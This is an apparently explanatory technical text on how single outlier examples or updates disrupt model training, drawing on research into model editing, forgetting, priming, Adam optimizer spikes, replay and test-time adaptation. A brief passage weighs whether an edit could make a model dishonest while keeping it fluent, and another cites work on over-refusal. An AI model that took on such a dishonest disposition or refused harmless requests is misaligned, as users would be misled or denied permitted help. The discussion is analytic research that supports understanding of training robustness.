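ROME's collapses show that one update to one matrix can destroy a language model's general ability. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training, because they came from a programming mistake in a special-purpose formula. The mistake made the formula divide by the product of two mismatched keys, and a gradient step involves no such division. Meng and colleagues also presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and said they did not intend it for large-scale training.

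### Thousands of edits in a row

A system that follows the news would need many edits, and edits that are harmless alone can together damage the model. r-ROME prevents the sudden collapses but not this gradual damage. Gupta and colleagues found that after 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 98% of cases with r-ROME and 62% with the original program. Even with r-ROME, the model's performance on other tasks declined as the edits accumulated.

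ROME's successor, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Its formula adds the new key's contribution to C before inverting it, which works out to a denominator of 1 + kᵀC⁻¹k. This denominator can't fall below 1, so MEMIT avoids dividing by a number near zero, but its updates can still accumulate. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), both MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, failed after about 2,000 edits made one at a time.

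Liu, Liu and colleagues explain the difference between methods by how far the weights can drift. If a method doesn't account for earlier edits, the upper limit on the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. If it protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, the limit grows only with the logarithm of that number. Their own method keeps the limit constant by keeping a running summary of all the keys so far and adjusting the weights to match the result of making every edit together.

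They tested it on Qwen3-8B with 10,000 CounterFact edits, one per step. At the end, the model gave the new answer for 91.3% of the edited facts. It scored 70.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. The proof behind the constant limit assumes that keys and gaps never exceed a fixed size, so it excludes extreme examples. The experiment is better evidence about them, because a single edit like the Minecraft one would probably have ruined the rest of the run.

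Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, control the updates differently, by weakening the part of each edit that lies along the main directions of the existing weights. Llama3-8B kept its general abilities through 15,000 edits, made 100 at a time. The team stopped at 5,000 edits with Qwen2.5-7B because further edits caused severe collapse.

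*UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance over up to two million edits. It rescales each edit's gradients using a running mean and standard deviation, much as Pop-Art rescales targets. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, refined this method and examined why it works. After 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B, their version gave the right answer for 78.9% of the edited facts. Without the rescaling, it scored 39.1%, the same as the unedited model. They describe this as a collapse, but the edits seem to have had almost no effect in this test.

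High success rates in model editing also depend on how researchers test the model. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) criticizes tests that give the model the correct earlier words of an answer as it generates each new word. When models had to continue from their own words, as they do in normal use, every editing method succeeded less often.

All these methods aim to change facts, such as who made a game or where a university is. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other editors to moral judgements, using the phrase that describes an action as the subject of the edit. Each edit still targets a judgement about a particular action, which is much narrower than a disposition such as honesty. A collapsed model loses its honesty and its habit of refusing harmful requests, but only because it can no longer write a sensible answer to anything. Making a model dishonest while keeping it fluent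 and capable would take a much more selective change.

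## Why a step on one example changes behaviour elsewhere

Unlike the one-parameter delivery app, a large network has enough parameters to learn from the snowstorm without disrupting its other behaviour. How much damage the update does depends on how much the new example's gradient overlaps with the gradients of what the network has already learned.

### The overlap rule

Every old case has a gradient of its own, g_old. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the old error changes by about g_old · Δ. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. An update on a new example moves the parameters by Δ = −η × g_new, so

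change in old error ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

If the dot product is negative, learning the new example raises the old error. If it is positive, the old error falls, and if it is zero, the old error stays about the same. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the same rule with a remainder that shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so the rule is reliable only for small steps.

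The dot product also equals the length of one gradient times the length of the other times the cosine of the angle between them. Damage therefore requires both a large step and some overlap, but if the step is very large, a little overlap is enough. An outlier whose gradient is 1,000 times the normal length, with an overlap of only 1%, changes the old error ten times as much as an ordinary example with complete overlap. This is a good reason to measure interference by the size of an update as well as its angle, as *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) does. Some earlier measures used only the cosine.

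Suppose a model has two weights, multiplies each by its matching input and adds the results. The weights are (1, 0), so the model correctly gives 1 for an old case with input (1, 0). Then an outlier arrives with input (3, 4) and target −47. The model predicts 3, so the error is 50. The gradient is the error times the input, or (150, 200). With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights move to (−0.5, −2), and the model's answer to the old case changes from 1 to −0.5.

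Now suppose the outlier had been (0, 5) with target −50. The error is again 50, and the gradient, (0, 250), is as long as before. But the weights move to (1, −2.5), and the old answer is still 1.

| | Outlier (3, 4) | Outlier (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Error before the update | 50 | 50 |
| Error after the update | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Length of the step | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Dot product with the old input | 3 | 0 |
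| Old answer after the update | −0.5 | 1 |

The model learned equally well from both outliers, but only the first one made the old answer worse. In a linear model like this one, the change in the old answer is exactly −η × error × (old input · new input), which for the first outlier is −0.01 × 50 × 3 = −1.5.

The rule for errors is also inaccurate in this example. The old answer was exactly right, so the gradient of its squared error was zero. The rule therefore predicts no increase in error, but half the squared error rises from 0 to 1.125. If the correct answer had been 1.2, the rule would have predicted a rise of 0.3, while the true rise would have been 1.425. For something the model has learned thoroughly, it is better to track the change in its answer than the first-order change in its error.

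Zero overlap may also disappear as training continues. Suppose the two-weight model has a second layer that multiplies the first layer's result by a third weight, v, which starts at 1. The outlier (0, 5) produces a zero at the first layer, so the gradient for v is also zero, and the first update still leaves the old answer unchanged. But that update changes what the first layer produces for the outlier. If the model trains on the outlier again, v rises from 1 to about 5.7, which multiplies the old answer by the same factor.

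*Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (2026) proves a general result for deep linear networks, which have many layers but only multiply and add. If only the first layer is trained, training on a new input at right angles to all the old ones leaves every old output unchanged, however many steps it takes. The interference comes from training all the layers together.

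### The same rule for words

A language model outputs probabilities for many possible tokens, so one number can't describe its error. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed how training on one prompt, x, changes the model's answers to another prompt, x′. Their formula is

change in log-probabilities at x′ ≈ −η × A × K × G

G is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct ones at x. K measures how similar the two prompts are to the model, using dot products of their sensitivities. A converts changes in raw scores, called logits, into changes in log-probabilities, because the probabilities must add up to 1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) compares G to a force that A and K shape.

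G corresponds to the size of the error and K to the overlap. K depends on which parameters the two prompts use, which may not match how similar the prompts seem to a person. Prompts on unrelated subjects can still share internal features, such as a persona direction, which is a direction in the model's activations that tracks a character trait.

Ren and Sutherland suggest that this kind of spillover explains some hallucinations, in which a model answers question A with phrases or facts it learned for question B. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, when a model declines harmless requests. It simplifies the problem by tracking only the first token of each answer, because earlier work found that this token largely determines whether a model refuses.

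Ren and Sutherland also describe a "squeezing effect", which appears when training lowers an answer's probability. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and an update penalizes the third. The gradient lowers that answer's logit and raises the other two in proportion to their current probabilities. If the learning rate is 1 and the update acts directly on the logits, the probabilities become 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The most likely answer gains probability, while the second loses about half of its own even though the update didn't penalize it.

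This can backfire in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer isn't already the model's most likely answer, the squeeze can lower its probability too. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less likely. For online systems, it means that punishing an answer the model would almost never have given isn't necessarily safe.

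### One correction and 3,600 old questions

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, measured how training a model on one example affects its answers to others. They took three language models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters and collected questions that each model got wrong. Starting from the original model each time, they corrected one error and tested the updated model on 100 old examples from each of 36 tasks. Each correction normally took 30 training steps on the same question, so the results show the effect of repeated training on one example rather than a single update.

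FLAN-T5, one of the models, answered "Media release" when asked which of four activities could not serve as evaluation research. The researchers trained it to answer "Behavior study" instead. After this correction, it got an unrelated example wrong, classifying two questions about losing weight quickly as different when it had previously classified them correctly as duplicates.

On the evaluation question, training lowered the logit for "not" by 3.38 and the logit for "duplicates" by 3.78. This made no difference there, because neither word was a plausible answer. Roughly a tenth of each change carried over to the weight-loss question, lowering "not" by 0.26 and "duplicates" by 0.40. This turned a 0.07 lead for "duplicates" into a 0.07 lead for "not".

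The small overlap changed the answer only because the model had just slightly preferred "duplicates" before. If it had preferred "duplicates" by a wide margin, it would have given the same answer even after the change.

The overall damage varied greatly between models. A single fix lowered accuracy on the old examples by an average of 8.0% in BART0, the smallest model, and by less than 0.15% in the two FLAN-T5 models, even though their learning rate was ten times higher. The models were correcting different sets of questions, so the comparison is imperfect. The figures are also net, so an old question that a model newly gets right cancels one that it newly gets wrong. When Jin and Ren fixed many errors in a row, at lower learning rates, accuracy fell by 9.3% for BART0 and by between 3.3% and 5.5% for the FLAN-T5 models.

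They then tried to forecast which old examples a given correction would break. They scored the forecasts by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of predicted breaks that occurred with the share of actual breaks that were predicted.

| Forecast | BART0, last layer only | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 (780M), last layer only | FLAN-T5 (780M), all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag examples that earlier fixes often broke | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 48.4 |
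| Overlap computed from the last layer | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
| Trained forecasting model | 79.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 51.5 |

The overlap forecast did well when the fix changed only the last layer, where its calculation of the overlap is exact. When the fix changed every weight, the forecast did worse than simply flagging fragile examples. It still ignored the overlap in all the other layers, which takes a great deal of computation to include, so this isn't a fair test of the overlap rule. But it shows that a version of the rule simplified to save computation can fail badly.

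The simplest forecast does not use any information about what the model is learning, yet it came within about three points of the best method when all of FLAN-T5's weights were trained. Some old examples therefore seem easy to forget, whatever the new lesson is.

### Vermilion sand

Jin and Ren counted old answers that became wrong, whereas Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, looked for new material appearing where it didn't belong. They used another language model to help write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala", "electrician" or "haggis". The texts ranged from plain facts to randomly shuffled words.

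The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, substituting it for one of the eight ordinary training examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They then gave the model openings on the same theme as the text's keyword and measured how many times more likely the keyword had become as the next word. They call this effect priming.

One text stated that people most often associate joy with the color vermilion. After learning it, the model also gave "vermilion" as the color of sand, polluted water and human skin, though it had previously assigned high probability to more sensible answers. The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs, but didn't vanish.

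Of the several text properties that Sun and colleagues tested, the best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword, in its place in the text, before any training. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, the keyword tended to appear in other answers after training. Above that level there was very little priming. The pattern held across the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. In a small PaLM 2 model, it was already clear after three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart.

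At the model's output, a very surprising word gives only a slightly larger first push than a less surprising one. The error on the correct token is 1 minus its probability, which is 0.9 for a word with a 10% chance and 0.999 for a word with a 0.1% chance. The two words differ more in the factor by which their probability must rise before the model has learned the text.

If that distance fully explained priming, priming should increase with memorization. Sun and colleagues found this in PaLM 2 during the first five updates, but not in Llama or Gemma, and they say they still don't understand the mechanism. Surprise can't be the only factor either. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that facts that contradict a model's knowledge prime other answers significantly more than randomly jumbled ones do. In one case, a model learned the false statement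 that mammals appeared 79 million years ago, and then gave 79 when asked about mammals' running speed.

There is better evidence that surprise causes some of the priming. Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts that primed most, adding phrases that led up to the keyword and made it less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in the other two models, while the models still learned the original text. Discarding the largest 8% of the parameter changes reduced priming even more in PaLM 2, by a median of 96%, with little loss of memorization. The researchers found this second method by accident and can't fully explain why it works.

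The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when each text was placed in the model's prompt instead of being trained on, so the leakage depends a good deal on changing the weights.

### Does overlap predict what a model forgets?

The strongest evidence for the overlap rule in language models comes from Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*. They tested five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions, trained each model on the questions it got wrong, and then retested it on the ones it got right. They looked at the correctly answered questions whose gradients conflicted with the new training, and compared the third of them with the strongest conflict to the third with the weakest.

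| Model and test | Forgotten, weakest conflict | Forgotten, strongest conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.4% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.9% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ARC-C (school science) | 6.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MedQA (medicine) | 11.1% | 12.6% |

Forgetting was higher in the strong-conflict group in all twenty combinations of model and test, although the difference was sometimes negligible (last row).

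Yang, Zhan and colleagues also split the dot product into each parameter's contribution. In the smallest Qwen model on MMLU, 52% of the parameters contributed to forgetting, with a sum of −1,851, and 48% counteracted it, with a sum of +692, for a total of −1,159. Across all the models, between about half and three quarters of the parameters contributed to forgetting, so the conflict isn't confined to a small part of the network.

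However, Jin and Ren's follow-up, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024), found almost no connection between gradient overlap and forgetting. They trained separate copies of OLMo, an open language model, on 85 different tasks and measured how much each copy forgot of about 140,000 documents from the original training data. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the correlation between the gradients' dot products and forgetting was only 0.06. Similarity between the texts didn't predict forgetting any better.

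The two results seem to conflict partly because the studies used different methods. Yang, Zhan and colleagues compared the extremes and left out the middle third, which makes any relationship look stronger. Jin and Ren correlated every task with every document. They also trained on whole tasks, which moved the weights far outside the region where a gradient taken at the start would be accurate.

Fragility may also account for part of the gap that Yang, Zhan and colleagues found. A question that a model barely answers correctly usually has a large gradient, which makes its dot product with any other gradient larger in magnitude. Its answer is also the easiest to flip. Some of the "strong conflict" questions may simply have been ones the model barely got right, like the weight-loss question.

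Jin and Ren's follow-up supports this reading. They estimated how much of each document the model forgot after learning each task by multiplying one number for the task by one for the document. This method ignores any special relationship between a task and a document, yet it explained more than half of the variation in forgetting. Three such pairs of numbers explained at least 69%. The patterns were more complicated in newer and more capable models, and some had no obvious explanation. For example, the model forgot less of the documents from Stack Overflow, a programming question site, when it learned summarization, and more when it learned certain kinds of paraphrasing.

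### Following single updates

Unlike these studies, *A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) isolates individual updates. It examines updates made while three small language models were learning to sort news stories by topic, having already learned to classify the sentiment of a text. For a sample of these updates, it compares the predicted change in error on the sentiment task with the actual change. Across two of the models, 19 updates raised the sentiment error by more than 0.05, which is equivalent to lowering the typical probability of a correct answer by about 5%. The first-order rule accounted for most of the increase in 17 of them. In the other two updates, the curvature of the error made the increase considerably larger.

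The rule can also get the direction wrong. In a separate experiment with OLMo, the rule predicted that one update would lower the old error by 0.13, but the error rose by 0.29.

The rule worked only when Ruscio and colleagues applied it to the step the optimizer actually took. Their optimizer, Adam, combines the current gradient with a fading average of earlier ones. In each of the 13 training runs they replayed, the current gradients, taken over the whole run, pushed towards keeping the old answers, while the accumulated earlier gradients pushed towards losing them, so someone who checked only the current gradient would have concluded that the old task was safe.

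The models' old knowledge was often still there. In all 18 runs, the total probability the models gave to the sentiment answers fell, but in 16 the models got better at telling those answers apart. In one set of runs, Pythia's accuracy on the sentiment task fell to zero when it could answer with any word, but was 63% to 81% when it could choose only between the old answers.

Behaviour that rarely comes up in training may be especially vulnerable to updates on other examples. *FOGO* (2026) reports an image-recognition experiment with some common classes and some rare ones. While the updates followed the common classes, each step raised the error on the rare ones, by as much as 0.10. Refusal could be similarly vulnerable in an assistant that seldom receives harmful requests, though the experiment didn't test that.

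### Why large steps are harder to predict

An outlier is a hard case for the first-order rule, which assumes a small step. Su and Zhang (2026) examined the limits of such predictions in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*. In models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they tracked each fact's margin, the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong answer. A fact counts as forgotten when its margin falls below zero.

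Researchers nudged the parameters slightly in eight directions, recorded how the margins changed, and used the results to predict the effects of new nudges. At the standard learning rate, the predictions had a correlation of at least 0.974 with the actual changes. But when the researchers used the same predictive model to make five preregistered predictions about forgetting, all five failed.

The main problem was how far the parameters moved. In the smallest model, Su and Zhang had checked their predictions for parameter changes of up to 0.08. Making the model forget a typical fact took a change of about 1.4, roughly 18 times as large. Random variation in the training data alone would move the parameters by about 0.77 over a 40-step run, so every run left the range in which the predictions were reliable. These results are for plain gradient descent. With Adam, the responses stopped being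 proportional to the nudge after about ten steps.

First-order predictions were still useful for some facts. Su and Zhang used each fact's sensitivity to the parameters to estimate how far its margin could shift during a run, then compared this with the margin's distance from a boundary close to zero. The models retained all 1,436 facts whose possible shift was smaller than that distance in every test run. They retained most of the other facts too, but all the serious prediction failures were among those other facts.

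Su and Zhang clipped their gradients so that no single example could cause a very large update. Without clipping, one update on an outlier could move the parameters beyond the tested range. They also prove that two systems can respond identically to every small nudge and still differ completely in what they forget once the parameters leave that range. After an update that large, testing the updated model is the dependable way to find out which old behaviour has survived.

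## How an outlier's effect lasts after the update

After the snowstorm, each normal order removed a tenth of the excess in the delivery app's estimate, because the app stored only that estimate. Most large networks train with an optimizer that also stores running averages of past gradients. An outlier changes those averages as well as the parameters, so it can keep affecting updates long after the one in which it appeared.

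### Adam's two running averages

The standard example is Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and another of the squared gradient, v:

m_new = β₁ × m_old + (1 − β₁) × g

v_new = β₂ × v_old + (1 − β₂) × g²

step = −η × m_new / √v_new

The decay rates β₁ and β₂ are normally 0.9 and 0.999. Averaging the gradient smooths out noise, and dividing by √v keeps a typical step close to η, as in RMSProp. Adam also corrects for both averages starting at zero, but this correction has little effect once training is well under way.

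Suppose one parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so m and v are both 1 and each step has its normal size, η. Then an outlier produces a gradient of 1,000. This raises m to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9 and v to about 1,001, whose square root is 31.6. The step is therefore 100.9/31.6, or about 3.2, times its normal size. With plain gradient descent it would have been 1,000 times, so Adam seems to have limited the outlier's effect.

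But the outlier is still in m. It first added 100, of which 90 remains at the next update, 81 at the one after, and so on. These contributions add up to 1,000, and dividing by 31.6 gives a total push of about 32 normal steps. Nine tenths of the push comes after the outlier's own update, and nearly all of it arrives within 50 updates.

The outlier stays in v for much longer. An ordinary gradient of 1 now produces a step about 1/32 of its usual size. The excess in v shrinks by only 0.1% per update, so it takes about 6,900 updates to fall from 1,000 to 1, and even then ordinary steps are only 71% of their usual size. If ordinary examples pull the parameter steadily back with gradients of 1, they need about 800 updates to reverse the outlier's push, instead of the usual 32.

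| Outlier's gradient, relative to normal | First step, in normal steps | Total push, in normal steps | Ordinary steps shrink by a factor of | Updates until the excess in v falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 30 | 3.3 | 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 | 32 | 6,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 32 | 32,000 | 20,700 |

As an outlier grows, its total push on a parameter levels off at about 32 normal steps, the most RMSProp can reach in a single update. The slowdown in learning has no limit, so with an extremely large outlier, the bigger problem is that the parameter almost stops learning.

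A lower β₂ makes v recover sooner. At 0.95, a common setting for large language models, the same gradient of 1,000 pushes the parameter by only about 6 normal steps. Ordinary steps shrink 224-fold at first, but the excess in v falls to 1 within about 210 updates. Over the whole recovery, the parameter loses roughly 180 updates' worth of ordinary learning, compared with 5,600 at 0.999. However, a lower β₂ also makes the estimate of normal gradient size noisier.

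Lowering β₂ is risky if β₁ is very high, because the outlier can fade from v before it fades from m. *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (2026) analyses the push that remains in m. With β₁ at 0.99 and β₂ at 0.9, v is nearly back to normal after 110 updates, but m is still more than three times the size of a normal gradient. The outlier's total push exceeds 300 normal steps. The paper proposes scaling each gradient before adding it to m, which would limit the total push to about three normal steps at these settings.

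### Resetting the averages

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, found gradient entries up to 1,000 times their usual size during the first 1,000 updates of language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They counted an entry as a spike if it was more than 50 times its average size. Spikes appeared in every type of layer and in both of the model designs they tested. A cleaner dataset had fewer spikes, but still had some. The spikes coincided with small, easily overlooked bumps in the training error.

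Huang and colleagues tested whether the spikes did harm by setting the spiked entries to zero while training a 60-million-parameter model. This lowered the finished model's perplexity, so it had learned better without the spikes.

They also simulated a single spike by inserting a gradient of 10 at step 30 among random gradients that averaged 0.1. The running average m took about 50 steps to recover, while v had not recovered when the simulation ended at step 200. This was a mild case because the ordinary gradients varied so much that the spike was only about 30 times their typical size. If v had already settled before the spike, the spike would have shrunk later steps by less than a third.

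The proposed remedy, SPAM (Spike-Aware Adam with Momentum Reset), sets both averages back to zero every 500 updates and then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 updates. It also reduces any gradient whose square is more than 5,000 times v. In the worked example, this would cut the gradient of 1,000 to about 71. The total push would barely change, falling from 32 normal steps to 29, but ordinary steps would shrink by a factor of only 2.4 instead of 32. The next reset would remove the outlier's remaining effect on v, but the push would usually be over by then. SPAM therefore mainly protects the system's ability to correct itself.

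Huang and colleagues compared the final perplexity of models trained with different methods (lower is better):

| Parameters | Adam | Adam with ordinary gradient clipping | SPAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 34.09 | 33.33 | 30.46 |
| 130 million | 24.91 | 24.88 | 23.36 |
| 350 million | 18.77 | 18.51 | 17.42 |
| 1 billion | 16.13 | 15.22 | 14.66 |

SPAM did best at every size, although in the largest model ordinary clipping achieved about 60% of SPAM's improvement. Resets also discard useful information about normal gradients. Performance got worse when the team reset the averages much more often than every 500 updates, and dropped significantly without the gradual warm-up. Since the resets happen on a fixed schedule, whether or not a spike has occurred, some of SPAM's advantage may have little to do with outliers.

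### Does a bad example cause the spike?

More recent work agrees that Adam's averages matter, but it casts doubt on the idea that a bad example is what starts the trouble.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, produced spikes without any data. They used Adam to minimize θ²/2, a very simple error function. As θ approaches zero, the gradients shrink and v shrinks with them, so Adam multiplies each gradient by an increasingly large number. Eventually the steps overshoot and the gradients grow again, but v keeps falling because it still consists mostly of old, tiny values. In one run, the instability began at step 782, but v didn't start to rise until step 845. The error shot up in between and began to recover only after v started to rise.

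The delay in v can slow learning after a huge gradient, because v is still too large. It can also let a minor disturbance grow into a major one after a long run of tiny gradients, because v is then too small. An online system that has processed only easy examples for weeks may therefore be more fragile than it looks. When Bai and colleagues lowered β₂ in a language model with 187 million parameters, it had fewer spikes.

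Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested the bad-example theory by training small language models at high learning rates to provoke spikes. During one spike, a model had to complete the word "Commandery" and assigned nearly all the probability to "ible" as the next piece, which gave an error of 610. Random guessing would have given about 11. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the error fell to 12.7.

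Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest errors removed the major spikes, but the model learned less well overall. Skipping the batches that set off the spikes, and restoring an earlier state of the optimizer, only postponed them. Adding an adjustable scale to the model's normalization layers, which keep its internal activity in a steady range, largely eliminated the spikes in all five pairs of runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weakness was in the parameters and the optimizer's state, and that removing individual examples treats a symptom.

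*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open language model, found that batches with spikes often contained long, repetitive strings of text. Masking those strings made spikes less frequent. But the same string could cause a spike in a large model and not in a small one, or in one ordering of the data and not in another. Whether an example does damage seems to depend a good deal on when the model trains on it.

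*SPAM* and Chen and colleagues removed different things, which may be why they appear to disagree about whether removing outliers helps. Zeroing a few gradient entries still lets the model learn from the rest of an example's gradient, while ignoring a token discards everything the model could learn from it. Some tokens have high errors because they are rare and worth learning.

### Short spikes and long ones

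Most spikes in large training runs pass quickly. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training a 375-billion-parameter model with β₂ set to 0.95. The model's final training history includes 154 spikes, and half of those in the first phase of training lasted four updates or fewer. *COPUS* (2026) also reports only brief spikes, mainly when the batch size and learning rate increased together and v took a few updates to adjust.

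In one much worse spike, described in *K2-Horizon*, the training error rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 updates. When the team restarted from a saved checkpoint and repeated the same steps, the spike did not recur.

Longer spikes tend to do more harm. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, spikes of a few updates have little effect, while longer ones sometimes reduce a model's benchmark scores to nearly random levels. *K2-V2* (2025) reports letting short spikes pass but undoing long ones, because the long ones sometimes hurt performance on other tasks.

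A model's training error can recover from a spike even when its performance on new data doesn't. Bai and colleagues trained small models on a sequence task and compared the error on training data with the error on new data. After some spikes both recovered, and after others neither did. After one type of spike, the training error went back to falling normally while the error on new data stopped improving. After another, the model did better on new data than before. An online system that monitors only its training error could therefore miss lasting damage or undo a change that was helping.

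None of these studies isolates the effect of one example in a working system. Each update to the largest K2-Horizon model used about 34 million tokens, and there is much less evidence about how a system recovers when it learns from one conversation at a time.

### Replaying the snowstorm

An outlier's effect can also last because the system keeps training on the outlier. Many reinforcement-learning systems store past experiences and train on them again, which is called replay. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced a version that replays surprising experiences more often. It measures surprise by the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the value the system predicted and the value implied by what happened next. Favouring experiences with large errors makes sense if those errors mean there is a lot to learn, but a freak event also produces a large error.

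Suppose the delivery app stores 10,000 orders. All of them took 30 minutes except the snowstorm order, which took 630. If the app replays every order equally often, using small updates, its estimate settles at the average, 30.06 minutes. Now suppose that it replays orders in proportion to their errors. The error then counts twice, because it determines both how often the app replays an order and how far each replay moves the estimate. An order's total pull is therefore proportional to its squared error. If the estimate is x minutes above 30, the two sides balance when

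(600 − x)² = 9,999 × x²

which gives an x of about 5.9. The estimate settles near 36 minutes and stays there for as long as the snowstorm order remains in storage. One order in 10,000 now has about 100 times as much effect as it had with equal replay.

The full method is less extreme than this. As *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) explains, sampling strictly in proportion to error would make overfitting inevitable, so the method raises each error to a power that narrows the differences between them. It also gives less weight to updates from experiences that it replays more often than usual. If this weighting fully corrected for the extra replays, the app's estimate would return to 30.06 minutes.

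An outlier can also persist through the priorities given to new experiences. The system hasn't yet measured a new experience's error, so it assigns the highest priority seen so far to make sure the experience is replayed at least once. *Predictive PER* (2020) points out that this maximum never falls. After one enormous error, every new experience, however ordinary, gets a very high priority and crowds older ones out of replay until the system replays it and measures its real error. The paper's alternative is to base each experience's initial priority on its own measured error, limit extreme errors, and use a second network to predict priorities more smoothly.

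Limiting the errors doesn't help the system distinguish a useful surprise from noise. If a reward is partly random, its error stays high even after the system has learned the correct average. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) therefore tests a variant that sets priorities by the expected error in a situation instead of the error on one occasion. A single snowstorm would then get a lower priority, provided the system had seen enough similar orders to estimate the expected error.

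### When a mistake changes the next data

Recovery also depends on the system continuing to receive ordinary data. Suppose the delivery app stops offering a restaurant when its estimated wait is longer than an hour. The snowstorm raises the estimate from 30 to 90 minutes, so customers can no longer order from it. Without new orders, the estimate stays at 90 permanently, whereas 39 ordinary orders would have brought it back to within a minute of 30.

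Test-time adaptation creates an even tighter loop, because the model learns from its own predictions. It is meant to let a trained model adjust to new conditions, such as fog in front of a camera, without labelled images. A common method called Tent updates the model to make its predictions more confident, by reducing their entropy. If the model assigns an image a 60% probability of showing a cat and 40% of showing a dog, the update pushes it towards "cat", whether or not that is right.

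A model that gives every image the same label with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, so it satisfies this objective perfectly but classifies badly. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) adapted an image classifier to photographs with heavy artificial noise, and over time it began to put almost all of them in one class. Its gradients jumped as this collapse began, then dropped almost to zero. With milder noise, the gradients stayed steady and the model kept working.

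The drop to zero explains why the model doesn't recover by itself. Once the model is certain about every image, its objective no longer changes it. The jump suggests that a few noisy images with large gradients started the collapse, as Niu and colleagues believe, but the experiment doesn't show that any single image would have been enough to start it.

"Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World" reports that adaptation was less stable with very small batches, a mix of different image corruptions, or long runs of images from the same class. Part of the reason was batch normalization, which rescales the model's internal activity using averages from the current batch. Those averages are unreliable when the batch contains only a few images. Other kinds of normalization helped, but the model could still collapse.

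Discarding images with large gradients, or clipping the gradients, requires a threshold. Niu and colleagues argue that a general one is hard to choose because the normal size of a gradient varies between models and types of image problem. Their method, SAR, instead skips images whose entropy is too high. A threshold is easier to set for entropy, which always lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of classes, or about 6.9 for 1,000 classes. This removes some of the large gradients, but not those from images about which the model is already confident. For the remaining images, SAR looks for parameter values where a small change in any direction would have little effect on the entropy, so that a bad update does less harm.

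If the model collapses anyway, SAR can reset it. SAR keeps a running average of the entropy and restores the original parameters when that average is low enough to suggest collapse. Storing the original values takes little memory because SAR adapts only a small set of parameters in the normalization layers. However, a reset discards everything useful the model has learned since it started adapting. Resetting after every image would prevent damage from building up, but the model couldn't benefit from earlier images.

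*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR by also regularizing the model's internal features, on the grounds that collapse affects these as well as the final predictions. SAR's reset detects only excessive confidence, so it would miss a model that had started making wrong predictions with normal confidence.

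## Whether one example can change a broad disposition

An update that changed only a disposition would leave the model working but shift its answers in the same direction on medicine, money, code and every other subject, unlike the ROME edits that made models collapse. One example covers one subject, so it seems unlikely to have this effect, but less so if the model already has a shared mechanism for the trait that training on any subject could change.

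### One direction for many behaviours

The evidence for such a control comes from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it reads and writes. Many character traits seem to have their own direction in these activations, called a persona direction. The further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the trait shows in the text the model writes.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for finding these directions automatically from a plain description of a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the resulting persona vector is a difference in means. The method collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other.

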